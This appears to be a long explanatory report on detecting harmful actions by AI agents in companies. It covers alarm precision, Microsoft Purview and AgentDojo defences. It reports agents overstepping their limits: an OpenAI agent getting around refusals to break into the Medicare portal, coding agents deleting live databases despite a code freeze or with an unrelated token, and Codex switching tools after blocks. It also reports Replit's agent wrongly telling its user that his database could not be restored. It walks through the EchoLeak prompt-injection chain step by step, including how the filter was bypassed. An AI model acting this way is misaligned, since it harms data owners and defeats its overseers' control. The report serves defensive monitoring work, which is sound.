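An outsider can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the outsider can influence, and has a way to send data out. An agent that reads strangers' e-mails and browses the web but has no access to private data has none to leak. An agent that reads private files and strangers' e-mails but cannot send data out may give its user a distorted answer, but the attacker never receives the files. If the agent handles private files and can send messages but reads only trusted text, the attacker has no way to instruct it. Such an agent could still send a file to the wrong person by mistake, and a dishonest employee could still use it to steal data.

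Assessing each of an agent's permissions separately misses the risk they create together. A security team that approves access to the mailbox in January, company files in March and the web in May may judge each step harmless, although the last one makes it possible to steal the data.

The company can use the combination to decide which agents need the closest monitoring. It cannot serve as an alarm by itself, because the support agent reads a stranger's message, opens private records and writes back on every ticket. To raise an alarm, the monitor has to find a connection between the three, such as private data on its way to an address that first appeared in the stranger's message.

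### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found such a route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's e-mails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which needs only one e-mail to an employee.

1. The attacker writes the e-mail as an ordinary business request to a person. It asks for confidential project details and adds that, for compliance reasons, the answer should not mention the e-mail. This wording gets past the classifier that Microsoft uses to detect injected instructions.
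2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal material.
3. Following the e-mail's instructions, Copilot includes an image in its answer. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and contains the confidential details. Microsoft's filter removes ordinary links, but it misses a format that puts a short tag in the text and the address at the end.
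4. The employee's program tries to load the image as soon as it displays the answer. A security setting blocks images from unknown sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams preview service, which the setting allows. The service fetches the address, and the details reach the attacker's server.

The employee never clicks on anything and sees at most a broken image. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product that also began with an e-mail and ended with data in a web address, but the user had to click a link. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024 and EchoLeak in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published its findings.

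The only known EchoLeak thefts took place in researchers' own tests, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had attacked its customers. Reddy and Gujral therefore go a little far in calling EchoLeak the first known case in which someone turned prompt injection into actual data theft from a product in use. It is good evidence of how such a theft can work, but it doesn't show how often one happens.

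The steps of the attack suggest where each signal could have fired, although nobody has reported testing them against it.

| Signal | Where it could have fired | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| More records than the task needs | Step 2, when Copilot gathers material | Weak, because the user's own question may call for the same files |
| A store never used before | Step 2 | None, because Copilot searches the user's mail and files every day |
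| Access for a user with lower rights | Step 2 | None, because the employee may open all the files |
| Reading followed by sending outside | Steps 3 and 4 | The best chance, but the request goes to a Microsoft service |
| Decoy record | Steps 2 and 3 | An alarm only if Copilot happens to retrieve a decoy |

The check on user rights fails because it compares the files with the rights of the employee who asked the question, but the instruction came from an outsider with no rights. The monitor would have to detect that the e-mail had influenced the answer, which raises the harder problem of tracing who gave an instruction.

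A monitor that logged only tool calls would have missed the data leaving the company. It would have recorded a search and a reply, because Copilot only wrote an answer and the employee's program made the request that sent the data. The application's log could have shown more, since it contains both the e-mail and the answer. A monitor could look for web addresses in the answer that also appear in a message from outside, and then check whether Copilot had added anything to them. It would allow a newsletter link that Copilot repeated unchanged, but not the same link with a project name attached. This check has to finish before the answer appears on the screen, because displaying the answer sends the data. An attacker could also encode the project name so that it matched nothing in the files.

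Reddy and Gujral recommend marking text from outside the organisation so that the model treats it as information and does not obey it. The same marks would let a monitor detect when untrusted content had entered the conversation.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related attack that would have left even less evidence with the victim's employer. A hidden instruction in an e-mail made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send the results in a request to an attacker's web address. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated tests. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, only the provider could have seen the whole sequence, and the request might never have appeared in the user's browser or the company's device logs.

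### Microsoft Purview's monitoring of agents

Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management, which includes the automatic "Risky Agents" policy, looks for several of these signals. Scoring begins with a trigger event. For an employee, this might be a resignation, after which the system scores indicators such as downloads, printing and copies to personal cloud storage. Without a trigger event, a policy evaluates an employee's activity only if an administrator adds that person manually.

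Microsoft's documentation lists six trigger events for the Risky Agents policy:

- someone gives the agent a risky prompt
- the agent generates a sensitive response
- it opens files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, that are sensitive or that the company has marked as a priority
- it visits a risky website
- it shares SharePoint files with people outside the organisation
- its activity exceeds its usual level for the day

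Only the last of these triggers compares the agent with its own past, so the others can fire on an agent's first day. The list doesn't include decoys or access on behalf of a user with lower rights, although a company might imitate a decoy by placing a fake file among its priority files. The six thousand reads in the support agent's customer database would match only the last trigger, and only if Purview received a record of them.

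An administrator may need to set up monitoring for agents hosted outside Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft's training page *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* explains how to monitor individual agents with a different policy template, "Risky AI usage", which looks for prompt injection, protected material in the agent's answers, and sensitive information in prompts and answers. The administrator has to add each agent to the policy by name, as they would an employee, because agents do not inherit coverage from broader policies. If nobody adds an agent that is leaking data, Purview produces no risk signal, and in Microsoft's words, "Nothing distinguishes it from normal operation." A company therefore needs a complete list of its agents before this policy can protect it.

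In this second arrangement, scoring starts when the agent sets off a trigger event, such as sending data out of the organisation. An agent that has collected files for a week without sending any out may not have a score yet. Purview can detect triggers inside Teams, Outlook and SharePoint without a browser extension, but it needs one on the user's device to monitor what agents do in web browsers.

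Microsoft postponed the general release from December 2025 to spring 2026. In May 2026 its documentation still marked the Risky Agents template as a preview, and it is unclear whether Microsoft has completed the release since. Vendors often change preview features, so customers should check the status before relying on the policy.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him saying that the agent opened public and non-public files and that investigators did not believe it had reached any personal information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the agent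 gained access on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September.

During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

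This agent broke access rules, unlike the support agent that reads too many records. The case is still useful for understanding detection because its dates are unusually precise.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | Up to 54 days |
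| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails a public address for security tips | About four weeks |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the e-mail | About 36 hours |

The four weeks before the e-mail were a delay in telling the government, which better detection would not have shortened. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more facts first. In November the government announced that it would make immediate reporting compulsory, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). A reporting duty can shorten this delay, but only after the company has noticed the intrusion.

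OpenAI failed to detect the break-in for the first eight weeks. It found the incident by going back over billions of test and training runs, a search it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The records must therefore have contained enough to identify the break-in, but OpenAI lacked an analysis that ran at the time. Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and that the agent had found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A monitor can look for a run of refusals followed by success through a different route if the log includes refused calls.

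Searching afterwards is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI said in October its review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unintended way. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he credited this monitoring with enabling the company to warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than eight weeks, but it is one case, as described by the company, and an agent can copy a very large database in 48 hours.

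Many of the usual signals would have helped OpenAI little, because they are designed to detect an organisation's own data leaving, and this agent brought in somebody else's. OpenAI had no labels for files on an Australian server, and research agents routinely visit new websites. The data was also not very sensitive. It consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, so a score that multiplied deviation by sensitivity could have ranked the break-in below many harmless events.

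Services Australia apparently did not detect the intrusion. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail, and Albanese said that investigators would examine why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency had no agent account to profile, because the requests came through a public page without a log-in, but it could have profiled the server. A statistics server normally answers queries about medical spending, so if it lists its own files, reads its settings and writes a test file, it is departing from its baseline, whoever sent the request.

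## Detecting unauthorised changes to system configuration

An agent can open a company's database to the internet with one command, so the monitoring system can't rely on a high volume of activity to detect it, as it could if the agent were stealing six thousand records one at a time. For each change, the system has to check what the setting should have been and whether anybody asked for the new value.

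| What changes | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | An agent adds its own account to the administrators' group | Its later actions pass access control |
| Network rules | A firewall starts to accept connections from any address | Outsiders can try to log in |
| Logging | The company's logs now last one day instead of 90 | Evidence disappears before anyone looks for it |
| Scheduled jobs | A new job copies a folder every night | The copying continues after the agent has finished |
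| Deployed code | A new version of the payment service goes live | A fault reaches every customer |
| The agent's settings and tools | Someone edits its prompt or adds a plugin | The agent loses a restriction or gains new actions |
| The agent's stored memory | A note says that one supplier's invoices need no approval | The note influences later tasks |

Changes to an agent's tools and memory are easy to overlook because they may not alter any server setting. Jin and colleagues list added plugins among the threats to agents, along with "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The tool's name can stay the same, so the monitor needs to compare the full description with an earlier copy.

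### A firewall rule opened during a repair

Suppose a company's deployment agent, which installs new versions of its software, receives a ticket saying that the new version of the billing service won't start. The service can't reach its database because the database's firewall accepts connections from only one internal network, and the new version runs on another. The agent adds a firewall rule that accepts connections from anywhere. The service starts, but anyone on the internet can now try to log in to the billing database. A rule that allowed only the second internal network would also have fixed the problem.

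A customer of Railway, a cloud hosting company, described a similar repair on the company's forum. In *Incident Report*, murphycrews writes that Railway's agent was trying to fix a service that kept failing to start. The agent created a new storage area without checking whether one already existed, overwrote the working credentials and deployed the result without asking.

### Comparing the system with its declared state

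Many companies describe their intended configuration in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and creates the servers, networks and firewall rules they describe. To detect unauthorised changes, a monitor retrieves the current settings from the cloud provider, compares them with the declared ones, and reports each difference, which engineers call configuration drift.

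In the billing example, the files contain one firewall rule and the live firewall has two. If the monitor runs every hour on the hour, it reports the extra rule at 15:00, after the database has been exposed for 55 minutes. Netwrix, which sells software of this kind, argues that the comparison avoids inferring anyone's intent. The comparison also works the same way whether a person, a script or an agent made the change.

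Comparing the firewall's rules with the declared files doesn't detect a rule that the agent adds to those files and deploys from there, because the files and the firewall then match. It also misses a rule that the agent adds and removes between two comparisons, for example at 14:05 and 14:50.

Harmless drift is common. *RIVA* (2026) attributes it to faults during installation, automatic scaling and manual emergency fixes. In interviews at a major cloud provider, *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) found that engineers bypass the files during an incident because they need a fix immediately. If they never copy the fix back, the difference remains, and the team that maintains the files may not know when or why it arose.

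Filtering configuration drift by severity reduces the number of alerts. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents tfdrift, a program that sorts drift into four risk levels by resource type and the setting that changed. In a test on more than 150 Terraform workspaces, filtering by severity removed 73% of alerts and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 alerts were relevant, an analyst would have 270 left to read, but the filter would have removed six relevant ones, which could include an open firewall.

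### Matching each change to an approved request

A monitor can start from the cloud provider's audit log, which records the account that made each change and the values it set. For every change, the monitor looks for an approved request that covers the same resource, kind of change and period. If it finds none, it raises an alarm that includes the agent's name, which it can do as soon as the log entry arrives.

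The result depends on how precise the ticket is. If the ticket lets the agent change only the billing service's version and memory limit, the firewall rule is clearly outside it. If the ticket says "get the billing service running", a program cannot easily tell whether that covers the rule, and a language model asked to judge might accept the rule because it did get the service running.

Approving the exact change avoids this ambiguity. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes a Railway feature that collects proposed changes and shows them as a diff (a list of what will be added, altered or removed) before any take effect. Railway offers this for review before deployment, but a monitor could also compare the approved diff with the changes recorded in the audit log.

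Matching would catch an agent that edits the declared files without permission, but it would miss a bad change that a reviewer has approved. It would also raise false alarms when engineers fix an outage before writing the request.

### Baselining who changes what

The monitor builds a behavioural baseline by counting how often each account makes each kind of change to each kind of resource. If a deployment agent has installed 200 versions without ever altering a firewall, its first firewall change raises an alarm. If it regularly adds firewall rules for new services, an unusually broad rule looks routine unless the monitor also records how many addresses each rule lets in.

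Many important changes are rare, so a baseline may contain no examples of them. Suppose a company's engineers make four legitimate firewall changes a year, at random times. A 90-day baseline will contain one on average, but there is about a 37% chance (`e^−1`) that it contains none, which would leave the next legitimate change without a precedent. Separate baselines for each engineer would contain even fewer examples. The agent's clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that needed a firewall change in 1.5% of deployments would still have a 5% chance of making none in 200.

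The company can raise an alarm for every rare and dangerous change without needing a baseline. Four alarms a year take little time to review. Doing the same for harmless changes would be tiresome, since a thousand kinds that each occur once a year would produce nearly three alarms a day.

Each method can catch a change that the other two miss, and some changes get past all of them.

| Change | Declared state | Approved requests | Baseline |
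|---|---|---|---|
| An installation fault silently leaves out a firewall rule | Alarm | No alarm, because someone approved the installation | No alarm |
| An agent that often adds firewall rules puts one in the declared files without approval | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| A thief uses a manager's account to approve a new rule and deploy it from the files | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if the manager never changes firewalls |
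| A network engineer adds an overly broad rule to the files with a colleague's approval | No alarm | No alarm | Probably no alarm |

### Changes to rights and logging

An agent that makes itself an administrator has not yet damaged anything, so a score based on immediate harm may be low. But access control will then allow actions it would previously have refused. Switching off a log also causes no immediate harm, but if the support agent stops the database's read log and then opens six thousand records, the monitor receives no events and the agent appears idle.

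These changes should therefore trigger their own alarm, whatever the risk score. The same rule should cover less obvious ways of widening an agent's rights or hiding its work, such as giving it a new tool, storing a note that it no longer needs approval, or raising the monitor's alarm threshold. The monitor should also raise an alarm when expected events stop arriving. Some of these alarms will have harmless causes, such as a company cutting back logging to save on storage costs. Checking for an approved request can settle most such cases quickly.

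### Whether anyone can undo the change

Analysts should generally give an alarm higher priority the less time they have left to undo the damage. If a cloud provider keeps deleted databases for 48 hours, a deletion on Friday evening becomes permanent on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone is back at work. If the provider erases databases at once, an alarm can only prompt a search for backups, which is a reason to require approval before the deletion.

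Restoring a setting may not reverse the effects of the change. The company can remove the billing firewall rule in seconds, but it cannot recall any data that an outsider copied during the 55 minutes. The rule should therefore remain a high-priority issue until someone has removed it and checked the database's connection log.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

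Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss when he returned to the project. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he wondered whether the agent had deleted the database since his last session. None of the published accounts mentions an alarm or gives the time of the deletion, so the delay between the deletion and its discovery is unknown.

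The public evidence is mainly chat messages that Lemkin posted, not a database log. When he questioned the agent, it answered that it had run database commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A model generates such an answer afterwards, and it may be wrong. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but the restoration worked. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's own guide, the rollback feature covered database changes.

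SaaStr later explained that the app used one database for both development and live data. This would have made a baseline of normal behaviour less useful, because coding agents often delete and rebuild test data. A comparison with declared settings might also have missed the loss, since those settings usually describe the database server, not its records. Matching changes to approved requests had the best chance of detecting it. No changes are approved during a freeze, so every command that alters data should raise an alarm. However, Lemkin's freeze existed only as instructions in a chat, and a monitor would have needed it as a setting. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

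### Damage by coding agents since Replit

The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding tool Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) rather than AI. Both accounts could be true, since a role may permit a deletion that an agent then carries out. Comparing the role's actual permissions with its declared ones might have exposed the problem beforehand, if someone had declared narrower ones. Amazon has not published a log that would settle the matter.

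A deletion in February 2026 shows what can happen when the record of the declared system is wrong. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes using the coding agent Claude Code to add a website to the cloud account that ran his course platform, DataTalks.Club. He had left Terraform's state file, which lists the live resources that Terraform manages, on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run.

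Grigorev then copied the old files across, and the agent replaced the current state file with the old one without his noticing. To remove the duplicates, the agent ran a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, which now included the live platform. Grigorev found the site down at about 11 p.m. Amazon's event log still listed a backup from 2 a.m., but he could not open it. Amazon's support staff found that the deletion request had covered the database and all its snapshots. They restored a copy 24 hours later.

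The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, is better documented because both the company and its cloud provider, Railway, described it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a Railway storage volume that held live data.

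The request Crane published was a single call to "volumeDelete" with the volume's identifier and a valid token. Abdelwahab confirms that Railway's system treated the call like one from an automatic deployment program. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, so a baseline for the token might have flagged its first volume deletion. No one had approved the deletion either. But an alarm for widened permissions would not have gone off, because the token already had access to the whole account and the agent could use it without changing any settings.

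Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken nine seconds. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which would have given Crane enough time to undo the deletion.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data. Abdelwahab later reported that the company had recovered everything and that the deletion had made intact backups look unavailable in the dashboard. An analyst ranking the alarm by how reversible the deletion was would have had to rely on the same misleading dashboard.

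## How often the alarms are right

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. The monitoring system catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about ten true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so only one alarm in a thousand is true. At five minutes per alarm, the company would need more than a hundred analysts to review them all.

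The share of alarms that point to a real problem is the system's precision. It depends on the base rate p (the share of all actions that are harmful), the detection rate d (the share of harmful actions that raise an alarm) and the false positive rate f (the share of harmless actions that do):

`precision = p·d / (p·d + (1−p)·f)`

With ten harmful actions in a million and a detection rate of 99%, the false positive rate determines almost everything.

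| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate must be about one in 100,000. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% hardly helps, since it adds only one true alarm every ten days. People who hear that a detector is "99% accurate" tend to overlook how rare harmful actions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

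Axelsson (1999) set out this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day, and two daily intrusions that leave ten records each. If a detector flagged every intrusion record and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be right, but only about 2% would be right if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000.

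In the August 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. The two anomaly detectors with usable results had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some other detectors, including the best of those that look for known attack patterns, came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate because nobody had measured it.

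Axelsson also found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Intruders can exploit this distrust. He wrote that security experts had long known that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

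### Actions, tasks and incidents

A false positive rate means little unless the reader knows what the monitor scores. If it scores whole tasks of 12 actions each, the million actions become about 83,000 tasks, and a false positive rate of one in 8,400 tasks is low enough for half the alarms to be right. This requirement looks 12 times easier to meet than the one for single actions, but the analysts still get ten false alarms a day. False alarms per day are therefore a fairer way to compare two monitors on the same agents.

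Precision can also look too good if the monitor counts every action in one incident as a separate success. On the day of the six thousand reads, a monitor that flagged 99% of them and raised ten false alarms elsewhere would have 5,940 true alarms and a precision of 99.8%. If it grouped the reads into one case, the analyst would open 11 cases and find one real problem.

Requiring several signals before raising an alarm can greatly improve precision. In the opening example, the odds that an action is harmful start at about 1 to 100,000. A signal that appears in 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones multiplies the odds by 99. The odds rise to about 1 to 1,000 after one such signal, 1 to 10 after two, and almost 10 to 1 after three.

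This calculation assumes that the signals are independent when the action is harmless, but a new assignment can set off several at once. Waiting for more signals also gives a harmful agent more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies for how long to wait before acting, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

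### Seven sets of error rates from AgentDojo

Researchers usually test agent monitors, including TraceAegis and NEXUS, on datasets with a far higher share of harmful examples than a company would see, so the results do not show how often a company's alarms would be right.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer a more useful comparison, with false positive and false negative rates for six defences and an undefended agent, all running on GPT-4o. A false negative is a harmful case that the defence misses. The test is AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools to carry out a user's tasks while facing prompt injection.

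One of the six defences is their own system, TAS. Before each step, TAS generates 200 possible outcomes and scores the risk of each with fixed rules and a second language model. It then takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5% of scores. If this average exceeds what remains of a risk budget for the whole task, TAS rejects the step and tries another. After repeated failures, it ends the task with a safe reply.

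| Method | Reported false positive rate | Tasks completed | Reported false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAS | 36.68% | 63.32% | 3.93% |
| Progent | 37.28% | 62.72% | 46.51% |
| No defence | 43.26% | 56.74% | 47.51% |
| Firewalls | 47.21% | 52.79% | 12.74% |
| GuardAgent | 65.07% | 34.93% | 5.04% |
| DRIFT | 69.40% | 30.60% | 15.81% |
| Sentinel | 89.81% | 10.19% | 4.96% |

The false positive rates that Pan and colleagues report are the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete. They define the rate as the share of harmless cases that the defence wrongly flags, but in every row it and the share of completed tasks add up to exactly 100%. An agent that failed a task because it misread a date would therefore count as a false alarm. Even the undefended agent, which has no detector to raise an alarm, has a reported rate of 43.26%.

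The reported false negative rates likewise equal the share of attacks that succeeded. If the model ignored an injected instruction, the attack counts as caught even if nothing detected it. More than half of the attacks on the undefended agent failed this way. Calculated this way, an undefended agent running the older Llama3-70B would have a false negative rate of 0.18%, far lower than TAS with GPT-4o. The Llama3-70B agent completed only 11% of its own tasks, so it was probably too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions either.

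The comparison is still useful for measuring how each defence affects the amount of work an agent completes. With Sentinel, the share of completed tasks fell from 57% to 10%. With TAS, the agent completed slightly more tasks than it did undefended, but needed 2.34 times as much computation. Pan and colleagues ran the competing defences themselves, so an independent test might rank them differently.

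GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the results are very different with a newer model. When Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which is also no longer current, only 6.78% of attacks succeeded without a defence. TAS reduced this to 1.36% and left the share of completed tasks almost unchanged, at about 76%.

### Coding agents that look like password thieves

Ordinary work by agents can also set off alarms that used to point mostly to attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of data from June 2026, collected by the security company's protection software on customers' Windows computers. Sophos counted the machines on which an AI agent's activity had triggered a rule that blocks an action. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the count, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs for 28.8%.

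The most common credential rule blocks programs that decrypt the passwords and other login data saved in a web browser. Claude Code triggered it while operating websites through an add-on that decrypts browser data. Sophos considers this "almost certainly benign" but says the rule was right to fire, because password thieves do the same thing.

In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website. It used a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos's software blocked it. The agent tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a second Windows tool that attackers also favour, which the software blocked too. Sophos notes that switching methods after a block used to be a sign of a live attacker rather than a simple script.

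Some of the hits may not have been false alarms. Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not establish why. Another agent listed the passwords stored in Windows while running with its permission checks switched off. The computer's owner might well want to know about either action, even if nobody intended harm.

Sophos gives no totals, so the percentages describe only the mix of alarms. If 56% of affected machines triggered a credential rule, the problem would be small with 50 affected machines and serious with 50,000. Calculating a false positive rate would also require knowing how many machines ran agents and triggered nothing. Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump" and draws no firm conclusions from it.

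Sophos was also testing fixed rules. A separate baseline for each agent might stop flagging Claude Code's daily decryption of browser data, but would be more likely to miss a thief who used the same add-on.

### What a monitor finds within ten false alarms a day

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, by Jérémy Canale, measures how many attacks each detector finds before it has raised ten false alarms a day, a limit that reflects how little time analysts have. Canale simulated an organisation of 200 people with 343 devices, along with the software services they use. None of the monitored subjects is an AI agent. The organisation produces about 415,000 events a day, and Canale added 26 types of attack to its activity.

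| Method | False alarms a day at its normal setting | Attacks found at that setting | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack patterns | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| The same, with tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with links between accounts and devices | 19 | 71% | 71% |

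Behaviour baselines, the central method of UEBA, raised one false alarm for every 1,300 events when used alone in this test. Within the limit of one false alarm for every 41,500 events, they found only 7% of the attacks. They did much better when the system combined their signals with others.

The combination works by giving less weight to rules that fire often. If a signal has a score s and its rule fires f times a day, its weight is:

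`w = s / (1 + f/10)`

A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. The system then combines the weights of signals about the same account or device. "Tuned" rules ignore cases that they repeatedly flagged during a harmless warm-up period. In the last method, a signal about one account also raises the risk of the accounts and devices linked to it. This helps most with attacks that cross several systems, raising the share found from 62% to 81% within the limit of ten false alarms.

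The simulation has about 35 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real organisation would see. If the combined method with tuned rules finds 63% of them, or 22, and raises 11 false alarms a day, two-thirds of its alarms are right, counting each attack once. With one attack a month and the same number of false alarms a day, only about one alarm in 500 would be right.

Canale also tested attack types written after the rules had been tuned. The share of attacks found fell from 85% to 22% for the tuned rules and from 97% to 30% for the method with links. When the organisation grew tenfold but the limit stayed at ten false alarms a day, the share found by one combined method fell from 62% to 32%, because more harmless activity was competing for the analysts' attention.

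Results were much worse on real logs. On 58 days of log-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a test team had carried out attacks, the baselines flagged 32,000 new pairs of user and machine a day. Canale's systems raised only one alert that caught the test team when limited to 100 false alarms a day. The records came from one type of log and lacked the tables that link people to their devices, so a company with more complete data might do better. But this test is more realistic than the simulation, and it shows how common new but harmless activity can be.

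### Language models that review alarms

A company could have a language model review the alarms before an analyst sees them. Canale gave one of two Google Gemini models each alarm, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background about the account. If the model judged the alarm harmless with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

The smaller model reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 2.7 a day and raised precision from 57% to 88%. But it also closed every alarm for 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. The larger model, Gemini 4, did so for 12. Precision rises when a reviewer removes false alarms, and removing some true ones as well lowers it only slightly. A company that judged the reviewer by precision alone would therefore think its monitoring had improved, although its analysts would never see many of the attacks it had detected.

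Fixed limits on what the model may close reduced these losses. In the complete system that Canale recommends, alarms with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst. The model may close other alarms only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 detected attacks. In three further periods, it lost four attacks.

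Training a model specifically for this work can make it too willing to close alarms. Canale trained a small model with rewards for its verdicts. It earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If the chance that an alarm is real is p, the expected rewards are:

`close: (1−p) − p = 1 − 2p`

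`send to an analyst: 0.5p`

This part of the reward favours closing an alarm whenever p, the probability that it is a real attack, is below 0.4. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alarms for attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not test this directly.

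An attacker who adapted to the model's verdicts could make it dismiss more real attacks, although the fixed limits reduced the effect. *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) simulated an insider who tried to stay inconspicuous, though the simulation failed its own test of realism. In it, colleagues suspected the insider less than they suspected an innocent employee, but the insider's UEBA ranking hardly changed.

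### Measurements that are still missing

No independent organisation appears to have published error rates for a commercial agent monitor in everyday use, so buyers cannot look up how often products from Exabeam, Microsoft or Securonix raise false alarms or miss attacks.

Academic research does little to fill this gap. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and scored them on four measures of quality. Real-world applicability scored lowest, averaging 2.9 out of 5. They also warn that researchers are more likely to publish successful methods than failed ones, which could make detection look more effective than it is.

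The base rate is also unknown. The figure of ten harmful actions in a million at the start of this section is an assumption, as was Axelsson's figure of two intrusions a day. If the true rate were a thousand in a million, the same detector with a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 9% instead of 0.1%. The rate probably varies a lot between companies, and a coding agent with broad permissions may well cause more accidental damage than an agent that only answers support tickets. The precision of a vendor's detector at one customer is therefore a poor guide to its precision at another.

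A company could estimate its own base rate by reviewing a random sample of actions, including those that raised no alarm. This takes a lot of work when harmful actions are rare. If reviewers find no harmful action among n randomly chosen ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about:

`3 / n`

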